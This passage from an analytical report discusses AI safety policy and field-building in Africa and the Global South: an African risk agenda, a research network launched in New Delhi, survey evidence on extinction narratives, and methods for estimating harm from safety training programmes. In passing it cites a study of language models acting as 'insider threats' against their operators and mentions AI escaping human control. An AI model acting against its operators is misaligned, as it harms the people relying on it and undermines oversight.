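| Malfunction | Unreliability | Power cuts could interrupt AI tools for medical diagnosis |
| | Bias | Loan software rejected more applications from black South African women |
| Systemic | Job losses | A telecoms company's chatbot does the work of call-centre staff |
| | Environmental damage | Old electronics pile up at a landfill in Accra |

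The paper takes its three categories from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The African list omits AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks and the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, both of which that report covered. Under "loss of control", it discusses weapons in the hands of armed groups and mercenaries. The paper cites an Anthropic study of how language models could become "insider threats", which is evidence about AI systems acting against their operators, but only in a passage on unreliable AI in education.

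The paper finds that few African governments have begun work on AI safety. Of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, 11 showed some activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The index's researchers stopped collecting evidence in November 2023, so the index omits later policies such as South Africa's 2024 framework. A shortage of computing power will be harder to fix. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers would struggle to run the large automated tests that safety institutes elsewhere perform.

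The paper makes five proposals:

- Governments should base AI rules on human rights and protect the people most exposed to social and economic harm.
- An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models, study risks in the region and argue for African priorities abroad.
- Schools, universities and online courses should teach people to understand AI and recognise false content.
- An early-warning system should detect deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
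- The African Union should hold an annual forum for its 55 member states, which would also negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The paper gives no budget for any of them. The early-warning system could also worsen the first risk on the paper's list, that governments will use AI to watch their opponents. It would monitor social media, messaging services and radio, and help authorities, journalists and communities to act. Officials could easily misuse a system that flags "incendiary narratives" in Oromo or Swahili, and the paper proposes no specific safeguard against this.

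### The network launched in New Delhi

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, at an event whose title called it the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founders are:

- Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group
- the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university
- the Global Center on AI Governance, which employs several authors of the African agenda
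- ITS-Rio, which helped to propose a safety institute for Brazil
- the International Innovation Corps

Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, described the network's work as "field building". She wants civil-society groups to pool their skills and gather evidence from places where people use AI, because many of these countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She announced five projects for the first year:

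- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- work on how governments buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, developed with ITS-Rio and applied first to AI's effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools give doctors what they need

The project on government purchasing may have the most direct effect, because it could help officials set the kind of safety conditions that Kenya's technology envoy suggested. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Losing a public contract would be such a penalty. None of the five projects is about catastrophic risk, although the language benchmarks could include requests for help with weapons.

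The number of languages alone makes this work a huge task. Chair said that Africa has more than 2,000 and that Masakhane works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and keep it going.

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, and urged them to coordinate rather than compete. In Africa they already overlap a good deal. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* describes the centre as a partner in the hub at the University of Cape Town and a founder of the new network. This overlap should prevent some duplication, but it also means that agreement among the agenda paper, the hub and the network does not give a government three independent opinions on AI safety.

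The network's next large project is a Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says the report will identify harms specific to these countries and show where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network hopes to publish it before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027.

### Safety as a help to development

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that a ministry still trying to get people to use AI is mistaken if it treats safety as a cost it can postpone, because people and investors avoid technology they don't trust. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the choice between safety and development a "false dichotomy" in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*.

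One of their case studies is M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. They say strong security and the backing of established institutions reassured users, who adopted the service so widely that it transformed the economy. They expect AI to spread in the same way if governments make it safe.

M-PESA needed its users' trust, but it was also far more convenient than carrying cash across the country, so the case can't show how much of its success came from security. It also fits poorly with the argument for making rules first, because Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 and the country passed a general payments law only in 2011.

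The comparison works better for some AI risks than for others. Customers notice when a payment goes missing, and patients may notice bad medical advice, so a company that prevents these failures can gain business. Kenyan customers won't notice that a model refuses to help design a virus, and most of the benefit of that refusal goes to people outside Kenya. The argument from development therefore gives a Kenyan ministry little reason to pay for this safeguard.

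Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that neglecting security is expensive. They report that a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Their figure for Africa is less reliable. They say cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion, but that would put the whole continent's GDP at about $41 billion, less than half of Kenya's alone.

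### Who would speak for catastrophic risk?

People who worry mainly about catastrophe fear that a broad definition of AI safety will leave nobody working to prevent one. Victims of a biased loan program can complain, and a deepfake of a candidate angers voters. But an AI-assisted pandemic has no victims yet, and most of the people it might kill live in other countries, so each government gains only a little by helping to prevent it. If one small office is responsible for every harm from AI, the catastrophic ones will always look less urgent than the latest complaint, and after a few years nobody in the office may know much about them. The narrow definition at least reserves some people and money for a danger that politicians tend to neglect.

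The usual reason for reserving them is that a large enough disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who want to set existential risk aside, takes its title from this argument.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to this fear by saying that under a broad definition, work on catastrophe loses only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it won't. This is fair in principle, but making the comparison well requires people who understand catastrophic risks.

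The African agenda suggests that the fear is realistic. None of the ten risks it lists is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes or helps somebody start a pandemic, even though Cecil Abungu, whose ILINA Program concentrates on catastrophic risks, co-wrote the agenda.

A broad definition of AI safety need not leave catastrophic risk without advocates. A health ministry is responsible for every disease and can still employ epidemic specialists in years without an epidemic. Similarly, an African safety institute could study all ten risks on the list and keep two posts for catastrophic ones. Even if a broad definition did have this effect in Africa, the established centres would still have people working on catastrophic risk. But it might lose its advocates in African ministries and at the African Union, where ILINA hopes to have influence.

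The organiser in Ibadan thinks that serving Nigeria's interests and reducing global risk support each other. His definition of AI safety leaves out some valuable uses of AI, such as improving crop yields. He is concerned with whose values AI systems learn, with governments that let human oversight weaken, and with international rules that African delegates had little part in writing.

In his experience, Nigerian officials find existential risk abstract and Western, but respond immediately when he warns that the value of Nigerian work and data could flow to San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. A Canadian reader asked him whether countries outside the AI race should treat safety as a matter of national interest. He largely agreed, but did not think these countries had to choose between that and global safety. An official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect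 Nigerians better and contribute usefully to international negotiations.

He is probably right about training, because the same knowledge serves both purposes, but he is less convincing about what governments will want. A government that fears economic dependence might spend its money on its own models and data centres, the reaction Araujo worried about in Brazil. Its delegates might also give up a rule on dangerous models in exchange for better terms on data. The organiser's courses may help prevent this because they also cover alignment and catastrophic risk. He says participants ask why nobody brought them these ideas before.

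### Judging the debate in New Delhi

Each side says the other makes public debate worse. Readers can test at least part of that claim by checking whether participants' statements are accurate, which risks they cover, and whether they have evidence from the countries they discuss. Readers can also check who paid the participants and whether anything they said changed a decision.

South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) describes the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026, as the first in its series to take place in the Global South. The summit brought in new people. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) reports that the initiative and an Indian university centre brought close to 50 academic and civil-society leaders to the city. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026) describes a roundtable held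 alongside the summit with more than 40 civil-society organisations, researchers and others.

Their presence improved the local evidence. Sibande's example of a mistranslated emergency is specific enough for a researcher to test, but it is still an anecdote. Nobody at the launch said how often AI systems make such mistakes or how many patients those mistakes harm.

The range of risks covered is harder to assess. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) says that the summits' priorities have moved from narrow safety strategies in 2023 to inclusion, equity and development. The shift added many subjects but left less emphasis on dangerous capabilities. In New Delhi, leading AI companies committed to sharing data on how people use their models and to developing tests of performance in more languages. Neither commitment requires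 a company to check whether a model could help with a biological attack. Catastrophic risk did come up at the network's launch, where Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission mentioned the scientific report on frontier risks and said that identifying risks was not enough without tools to address them.

The coverage contains a few factual errors. For example, the Global Network Initiative dates the first summit, at Bletchley Park, to 2024 instead of 2023. Many of the larger claims are too vague to check. Three days after the summit, an editorial in The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, said the summit's breakthroughs "could have far-reaching and long-term implications". The editorial also praised the newspaper's own country, the United Arab Emirates, for its leadership in adopting AI and its projects with India.

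Funding disclosure varies. Brookings states below Wiaterek and colleagues' article that Google is one of its general donors. The Global Center on AI Governance names the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre as funders of the programme behind its African hub, and its annual report lists Google among its research partners. The African agenda has an author from the Canadian centre but no funding statement. None of this shows that a funder changed anyone's conclusions. But these networks often complain that foreign companies and governments have too much influence over AI in Africa, so they have a particular reason to disclose who funds their own work.

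It is too early to say much about influence on decisions. *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism*, an opinion article in Digital Terminal, says that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, but signing a declaration requires very little of a government. The companies' two commitments will be easier to judge at the Swiss summit, when it will be clear whether they have published the usage data and language tests.

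### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Their three online experiments involved 10,800 people, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

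Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk did what one would expect. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. If people have only so much worry to spend, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. It mostly did not:

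| Rating of immediate harms | Effect when first measured | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some differences would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, was borderline after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. The figures from that experiment imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

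This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about low- and middle-income countries, because no participant was recruited in one. Many Americans had already read a lot about AI by 2024, so five more headlines probably didn't change their views much. Such headlines might have a larger effect on people reading about AI's dangers for the first time, in countries where newspapers seldom discuss them. Wiaterek and colleagues say that public trust in AI is high across Global Majority communities. If so, readers there may begin with less concern about present harms, and a frightening headline could increase their concern about all of AI's risks, as it seems to have done in the first experiment. It could also persuade them that the danger lies in the future and that today's chatbots are fine.

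A group such as ILINA or the network in New Delhi could find out by repeating the experiment in Kenya, Nigeria or India, with headlines in local languages. It could also run the reverse experiment to see whether stories about biased loan software make readers less concerned about catastrophe.

Neither experiment would show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which leave open whether existential risk displaces other subjects in funding, expertise and regulation. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but in a ministry with three people working on AI, a week spent on disinformation takes time from work on biological weapons, and vice versa. The fear that catastrophic risk will lose its advocates therefore also depends on how institutions divide their time. The African Union's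 forum, if it goes ahead, could publish how many staff each member state assigns to each kind of risk.

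## How field-builders assess harm, and what their methods miss

Field-builders mostly look for harm with the methods they already use to look for success. They imagine how a project could fail, survey the participants, run a small version first, or estimate what a grant will achieve. These methods reveal many ordinary problems, but they are much less likely to reveal harm that is rare, takes years to appear or falls on people outside the project.

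### Thinking about harm in advance

A premortem takes an afternoon and can prevent harm as well as record it. Because everyone has to assume the project failed, a junior member can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal. The exercise can reveal any harm the planners can imagine, but it doesn't show how likely each one is, and planners who share a blind spot will miss the same harms. WhiteBox's founders thought of capabilities work as a possible harm, but Condor's organisers did not mention it. Inviting a sceptical professor or a former civil servant would probably improve the list more than another hour of discussion among friends.

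A theory of change sets out the steps by which a programme is supposed to achieve its aim. For example, a student attends a camp, learns to test models, finds a safety job and makes a dangerous model less likely to reach the public. Writing down these steps can reveal a gap, such as a lack of local employers, and helps organisers decide what to measure. But planners usually include only the steps that lead to success. The same student might take her new skills to an AI company, or put her professor off AI safety by explaining it badly. Organisers who include these outcomes in the plan know what to check for a year later.

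MATS, a large research fellowship, partly assessed its own potential for harm in 2023. In a reply to critics of rapid growth, it listed three possible harms: there could be more aspiring researchers than jobs, trainees could end up advancing capabilities, and naive or overly deferential newcomers could worsen the field's thinking. It also described its precautions, and in 2024 it asked its alumni whether they were working on capabilities.

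A published forecast includes a probability and a date, so other people can check it. WhiteBox forecast its successes but not its harms. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* claimed they could predict which kinds of field-building would turn out badly, and was willing to register predictions. The reader's rough test was whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand it. Publishing dated predictions about named programmes would let others check how well this test works.

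Forecasts of rare harm are hard to check. If a founder gives a 5% chance that her project will lose a ministry's trust, and the project keeps that trust, her estimate may have been right or far too low. Testing 5% forecasts would require collecting dozens of them and seeing whether about one in 20 of the harms happened.

### Asking the participants

An exit survey on the last day reveals dull talks, bad food and confusing material. A follow-up survey months later can also show what people did next. Both miss anyone who stayed away or has stopped answering emails.

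Arkose, which advised experienced machine-learning professionals, reported in its closing announcement that 179 of its calls came from emailing authors of papers at leading conferences. It asked for feedback from people who had taken a call, so its survey missed any researcher who found the email irritating and deleted it. When a reader asked why funders had turned Arkose down, the reply suggested, as a guess, that they might have worried about poor outreach putting off senior researchers. Arkose's survey could not have shown whether that worry was justified.

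Organisers can best learn about harm in a survey by asking about it directly, because a rating out of five alone will seldom reveal it. In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes whether the programme had made any of their outcomes worse. Seventy-two responded, a 46% response rate, and many said no. One thought they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. Another had come away feeling out of place in AI safety and had become less involved.

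MATS first reported that five respondents, or 7%, worked on capabilities. It then found that two of the five had not completed the programme in the period studied, and that two others had answered too late to be included in the statistics. That left one person, or 1.4%. Including late answers made it three of 74, or 4.1%. These figures are low, but a few people can change them a lot, and more than half of MATS alumni did not respond. Alumni who joined capabilities teams may well prefer not to tell the programme that trained them for safety.

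It also helps to ask what participants would have been doing instead. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants, who could give several answers. About 24% said they might have done alignment research alone without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. This question is more concrete than Condor's about "similar outcomes", and the answers give a baseline for harm because they show how many participants might have gone to technology companies anyway.

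Coefficient Giving ran the largest surveys by a funder, in 2020 and 2023, to evaluate its own grants and learn what leads people to work on global catastrophic risks. It questioned employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents had no list to choose from, so they were less likely to credit a programme just because they saw its name. Only five of the 329 people surveyed in 2023 named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, although an online course is the first thing many new groups offer. The answers mostly reflect what happened in 2020–2022, when the course was still new.

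These surveys were not designed to find harm. Coefficient recruited respondents partly through field-building organisations, so a student put off by a clumsy talk was unlikely to be included. The sample included people at AI companies, but the published results don't separate out those who worked on capabilities. Bergal, who published the results, accepts that field-builders can misrepresent ideas, alienate potential supporters or give influence to people who do damage. She calls her judgement that the good has outweighed the harm a "personal best guess" and invites readers who disagree to discuss it with her in person.

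### What 24 participants can show

Suppose Condor had traced all 24 participants in its South African camp and found nobody doing capabilities work. If each participant independently has a probability *p* of moving into such work, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)²⁴. For *p* = 5%, this is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, so finding no cases would not rule out a real problem. It would be surprising by the usual standard (a chance of less than 5%) only if *p* were above about 12%.

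The limit rises to about 15% if only 18 people reply, assuming the six who don't reply are no different. It takes 59 people without a case to lower the limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The number of programmes matters more than the number of participants when assessing damage to credibility, because one bad event can harm AI safety's reputation in a whole city. Even if none of the 17 local sites in the June hackathon had done such damage, the true rate could still be about one site in six.

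A small pilot is therefore useful for finding common problems but likely to miss rare harms. Starting with only 24 people also keeps most damage small, which is a better reason to do it than learning about rare harms.

The organiser should write down her conditions for expansion before the pilot begins, since afterwards she will have happy participants and perhaps a funder who wants to pay for three more cities. She might decide to pause if two or more of the 24 participants take capabilities jobs they had not planned to take. If the true rate of taking such jobs were 15%, she would pause 89% of the time under this rule, but if it were 5%, she would pause only 34% of the time. She would also have to wait a year or two to apply the rule, which a group that wants to grow quickly may not accept.

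### Working through a cost-effectiveness model

Funders can compare programmes by estimating how much useful work each dollar buys. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) explains a model built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. The model counts work in "quality-adjusted research years". One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The model weights each topic by its relevance, with adversarial robustness set at 1.

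The simplest example goes like this:

1. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates.
2. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would start in two years and work until 60 years from now, a total of 58 years.
3. With the programme, the scientist works on adversarial robustness, which has a weight of 1. Without it, the scientist works on something that CAIS thinks has little relevance to safety, which has a weight of 0.
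4. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 × (1 − 0) = 1.16 research years.
5. Ten students add 11.6 research years, or 58 for every million dollars.

The full model also includes ability, productivity, the chance of entering a good doctoral programme and the chance of leaving AI research. It discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work does more to shape a growing field. It estimates that a million dollars would produce 340 research years if spent on undergraduate stipends, 140 if spent on a student group at a top university and 19 if spent on a summer course that CAIS had discontinued. The figure for paying an exceptionally able scientist to switch to safety for a year is 170.

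The model's builders call most of its inputs "first-pass guesses", and one reader asked which came from evidence and which from CAIS's own opinions. The student group in the model is also based on groups like Harvard's, so a funder who applied the figure of 140 to a new group in Lusaka would be assuming that its members are as likely as students in those groups to get into a leading doctoral programme.

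The lowest weight in the published account is zero, so a graduate who makes AI models more powerful would presumably count the same as one who becomes a dentist. A funder can include the harm by giving capabilities research a negative weight, −*k*. If the same programme also gives each student a 1% chance of becoming a capabilities researcher who would otherwise have worked outside AI, the ten students add 10 × 58 × (0.02 − 0.01*k*) research years.

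| Harm from a year of capabilities research (*k*) | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 55 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −87 |

Giving capabilities research a negative weight can also make a programme look better. If the programme moves a student from capabilities research into safety, each year of her work is worth 1 + *k* instead of 1. Assessments that ignore harm therefore also miss the benefit of drawing people away from harmful work.

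Nobody knows the right value of *k*, and the weights for useful research are almost as uncertain. The model's builders think that switching between two plausible opinions about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. If weights can be negative, such a disagreement can also determine whether a programme is rated as beneficial or harmful.

Loss of credibility needs a separate term in the model because it affects people who never joined the programme. In the simple example, deterring one person who would certainly have become a safety scientist loses 58 research years. This is five times the programme's benefit, so a 20% chance of deterring such a person would cancel the benefit. The model can't include damage to public debate because it counts only technical research.

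### How one person can outweigh several

If a camp sends four people into safety work and one into capabilities work, and none of them would have entered those fields otherwise, it does good only if *k* is below 4.

Someone from MATS, commenting on Bergal's essay, thought that one new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and that a figure of ten would not be crazy. That puts *k* between 0.01 and 0.1, so the graduate who went into capabilities offsets very little of the camp's benefit. The usual argument for such low values is that safety is the smaller field. Someone who thinks the greatest danger is having too little time before very powerful AI arrives could reasonably choose a *k* of 5, in which case that graduate does more harm than the other four do good. If three of those four would have entered safety anyway, the camp has added only one safety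 researcher, and any *k* above 1 makes it harmful.

These averages leave out exceptional people, whom many programmes are trying to find. Suppose each of 24 participants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a company that does as much harm as 500 ordinary safety careers do good. The expected harm is 24 × 0.001 × 500 = 12 careers, or three times the benefit from the four safety researchers. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 1.2 careers, which is less than the benefit. No camp will ever have enough alumni to show which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

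A programme can also do exceptional good. One MATS graduate in the 2024 survey said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the fellowship. A fair estimate has to allow for both exceptional harm and exceptional good, which is one reason people who agree about everything a programme has visibly done can still disagree about whether to fund it.

### Capabilities: following the people who just missed a place

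The most useful comparison is between people who narrowly got into a programme and people who narrowly didn't. If a tenth of each group is doing capabilities work three years later, the programme probably wasn't the cause. Economists have used admission cut-offs in this way to study selective university courses in Colombia.

Selection at MATS seems to suit the method. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, roughly one for every two offers. In three earlier groups, information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did. People just above and just below the cut-off are therefore likely to be fairly similar, though MATS has not published a comparison of their careers.

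Drawing lots among borderline applicants would be better still. AI Safety East Africa turned away more than 100 people because it had too few volunteers to teach them. If it had chosen at random among the applicants it considered suitable, those admitted and those turned away would have differed only by chance. This would have been at least as fair as ranking them on small differences.

The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% in the share of people doing capabilities work, a study needs about 140 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 per group, or 18 camps the size of Condor's, so small programmes would have to pool their records. Some rejected applicants will also find another course, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any effect.

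Following people's careers takes less effort. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, one person reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships over a summer. In reply to a reader, the author estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. This may be the most direct published count of the feared outcome, but it has no comparison group and covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. The author calls the results "directional" because they relied partly on AI tools and quick personal judgements.

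It can also be hard to tell from a job title what someone works on. Two of the people Bergal interviewed have the title "member of technical staff", one at OpenAI and the other at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. An evaluator would need to ask people what they do, and should classify the answers without knowing who got into the programme.

Applicants, including those later rejected, should agree to this when they apply and be able to withdraw. Publishing results for a single small class is risky. If one of 13 fellows in Manila works on capabilities, the other 12 probably know who it is, so an evaluator should release only figures that combine several programmes.

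### Credibility: interviewing people outside the programme

To learn whether a group has damaged the reputation of AI safety, an evaluator has to talk to the professors and officials whose opinion matters, starting before the group approaches them. The evaluator could interview 30 people in a country at the start, after one year and after two. Some should be people the group does not plan to contact for the time being, since opinions of AI may change for reasons unrelated to the group.

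The interviewer might ask people what comes to mind when they hear "AI safety", whom they would call for advice on it, and whether they would accept a meeting with someone who works on it. If a professor says yes to a meeting at first and no a year later, the interviewer can ask why. Interviews like these would have been far more informative about Brazil than Araujo's anecdotes, because they could distinguish people who disliked the arguments from people who disliked those presenting them.

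yams, Jones and colleagues managed a study of about this size for MATS in 2024. They held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior people in AI safety and reported the views without attributing them. Their subjects already worked in the field or close to it, whereas a credibility study needs people who don't. Anonymity is also harder to protect in a small ministry, where only one person may deal with AI. The evaluator might have to report officials from several countries together, and should not be a member of the group or of the university that hosts it. Otherwise a polite official will say that everything went well.

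Thirty interviews are too few to detect a slight change in opinion, and the first interview may itself make people think about AI safety. The interviews could still reveal that a ministry has stopped answering emails. A group that can't pay for interviews can at least list everyone it approached and note who agreed to a second meeting.

### Public debate: scoring what people publish

To assess changes in public debate, the evaluator can draw a random sample of news articles, parliamentary speeches and policy drafts from before and after a group became active. Two people then score each text separately. They might record whether it contains a factual error, whether it mentions uncertainty, which risks it covers and whether its evidence comes from the country concerned. If the two scorers often disagree, the questions are too vague and need rewriting.

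An evaluator would need about 160 texts from each period to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share with a factual error. Attributing the rise to the group is harder. Debate about AI changed everywhere after ChatGPT, so the evaluator should also sample texts from a similar country without such a group, and check whether particular errors first appeared in the group's reports. Even then, in a country with a dozen regular commentators, the share can change because one of them retires.

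Scorers should be able to assess the group's texts without agreeing with it about catastrophic risk. A text with a reasoned argument that AI is unlikely to cause extinction may be better than one in which extinction is described as certain. Scoring published texts raises few privacy problems but misses private briefings, which may influence officials more.

### Cost, and who could do it

None of this is expensive for a large funder. The estimates below assume a wage of $30 an hour and exclude travel, translation and the comparison country.

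| Harm | Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capabilities work | Check 860 accepted and rejected applicants once a year for three years, at 15 minutes each | 645 | about $19,000 |
| Lost credibility | Interview 30 people three times, at four hours each including preparation and analysis | 360 | about $11,000 |
| Worse public debate | Two people score 320 texts, at 20 minutes each | 213 | about $6,000 |

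The total is about $37,000, more than half of what Condor spent on its South African camp, so no small group should have to pay for it. Coefficient could easily fund one study covering many groups. Small groups might also worry that they would lose their next grant if they answered honestly. A funder could promise that taking part won't count against them, though that promise would be hard to keep if the results were terrible.

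Some programmes have outside evaluators. *My guess for the most cost effective AI safety projects* mentions that Arb, a research consultancy, was evaluating AI Safety Camp, an online programme whose ninth edition had 133 participants and two organisers. Participants may tell an outside evaluator things they would not tell the organisers, but an evaluator who starts from the organisers' list of participants will miss the same people that the organisers' own survey missed.

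Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thinks an independent analysis would be better than one by a programme or its funder, and that the evaluator would need real expertise in AI safety strategy as well as data skills. An evaluator does need both to judge whether someone's research helps safety or capabilities. Interviewing officials in Nairobi or scoring Brazilian newspapers depends more on local knowledge, and a social scientist at a local university could do it with occasional help from a safety researcher.

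No funder or evaluator appears to have published any of these three studies for an AI safety programme. A founder can make the first one possible with little effort by adding two questions to her application form, asking what career each applicant currently plans and whether the programme may contact them in three years. She has to ask before the programme starts, because people who have spent a week hearing about AI risk can no longer reliably report what they had planned before.
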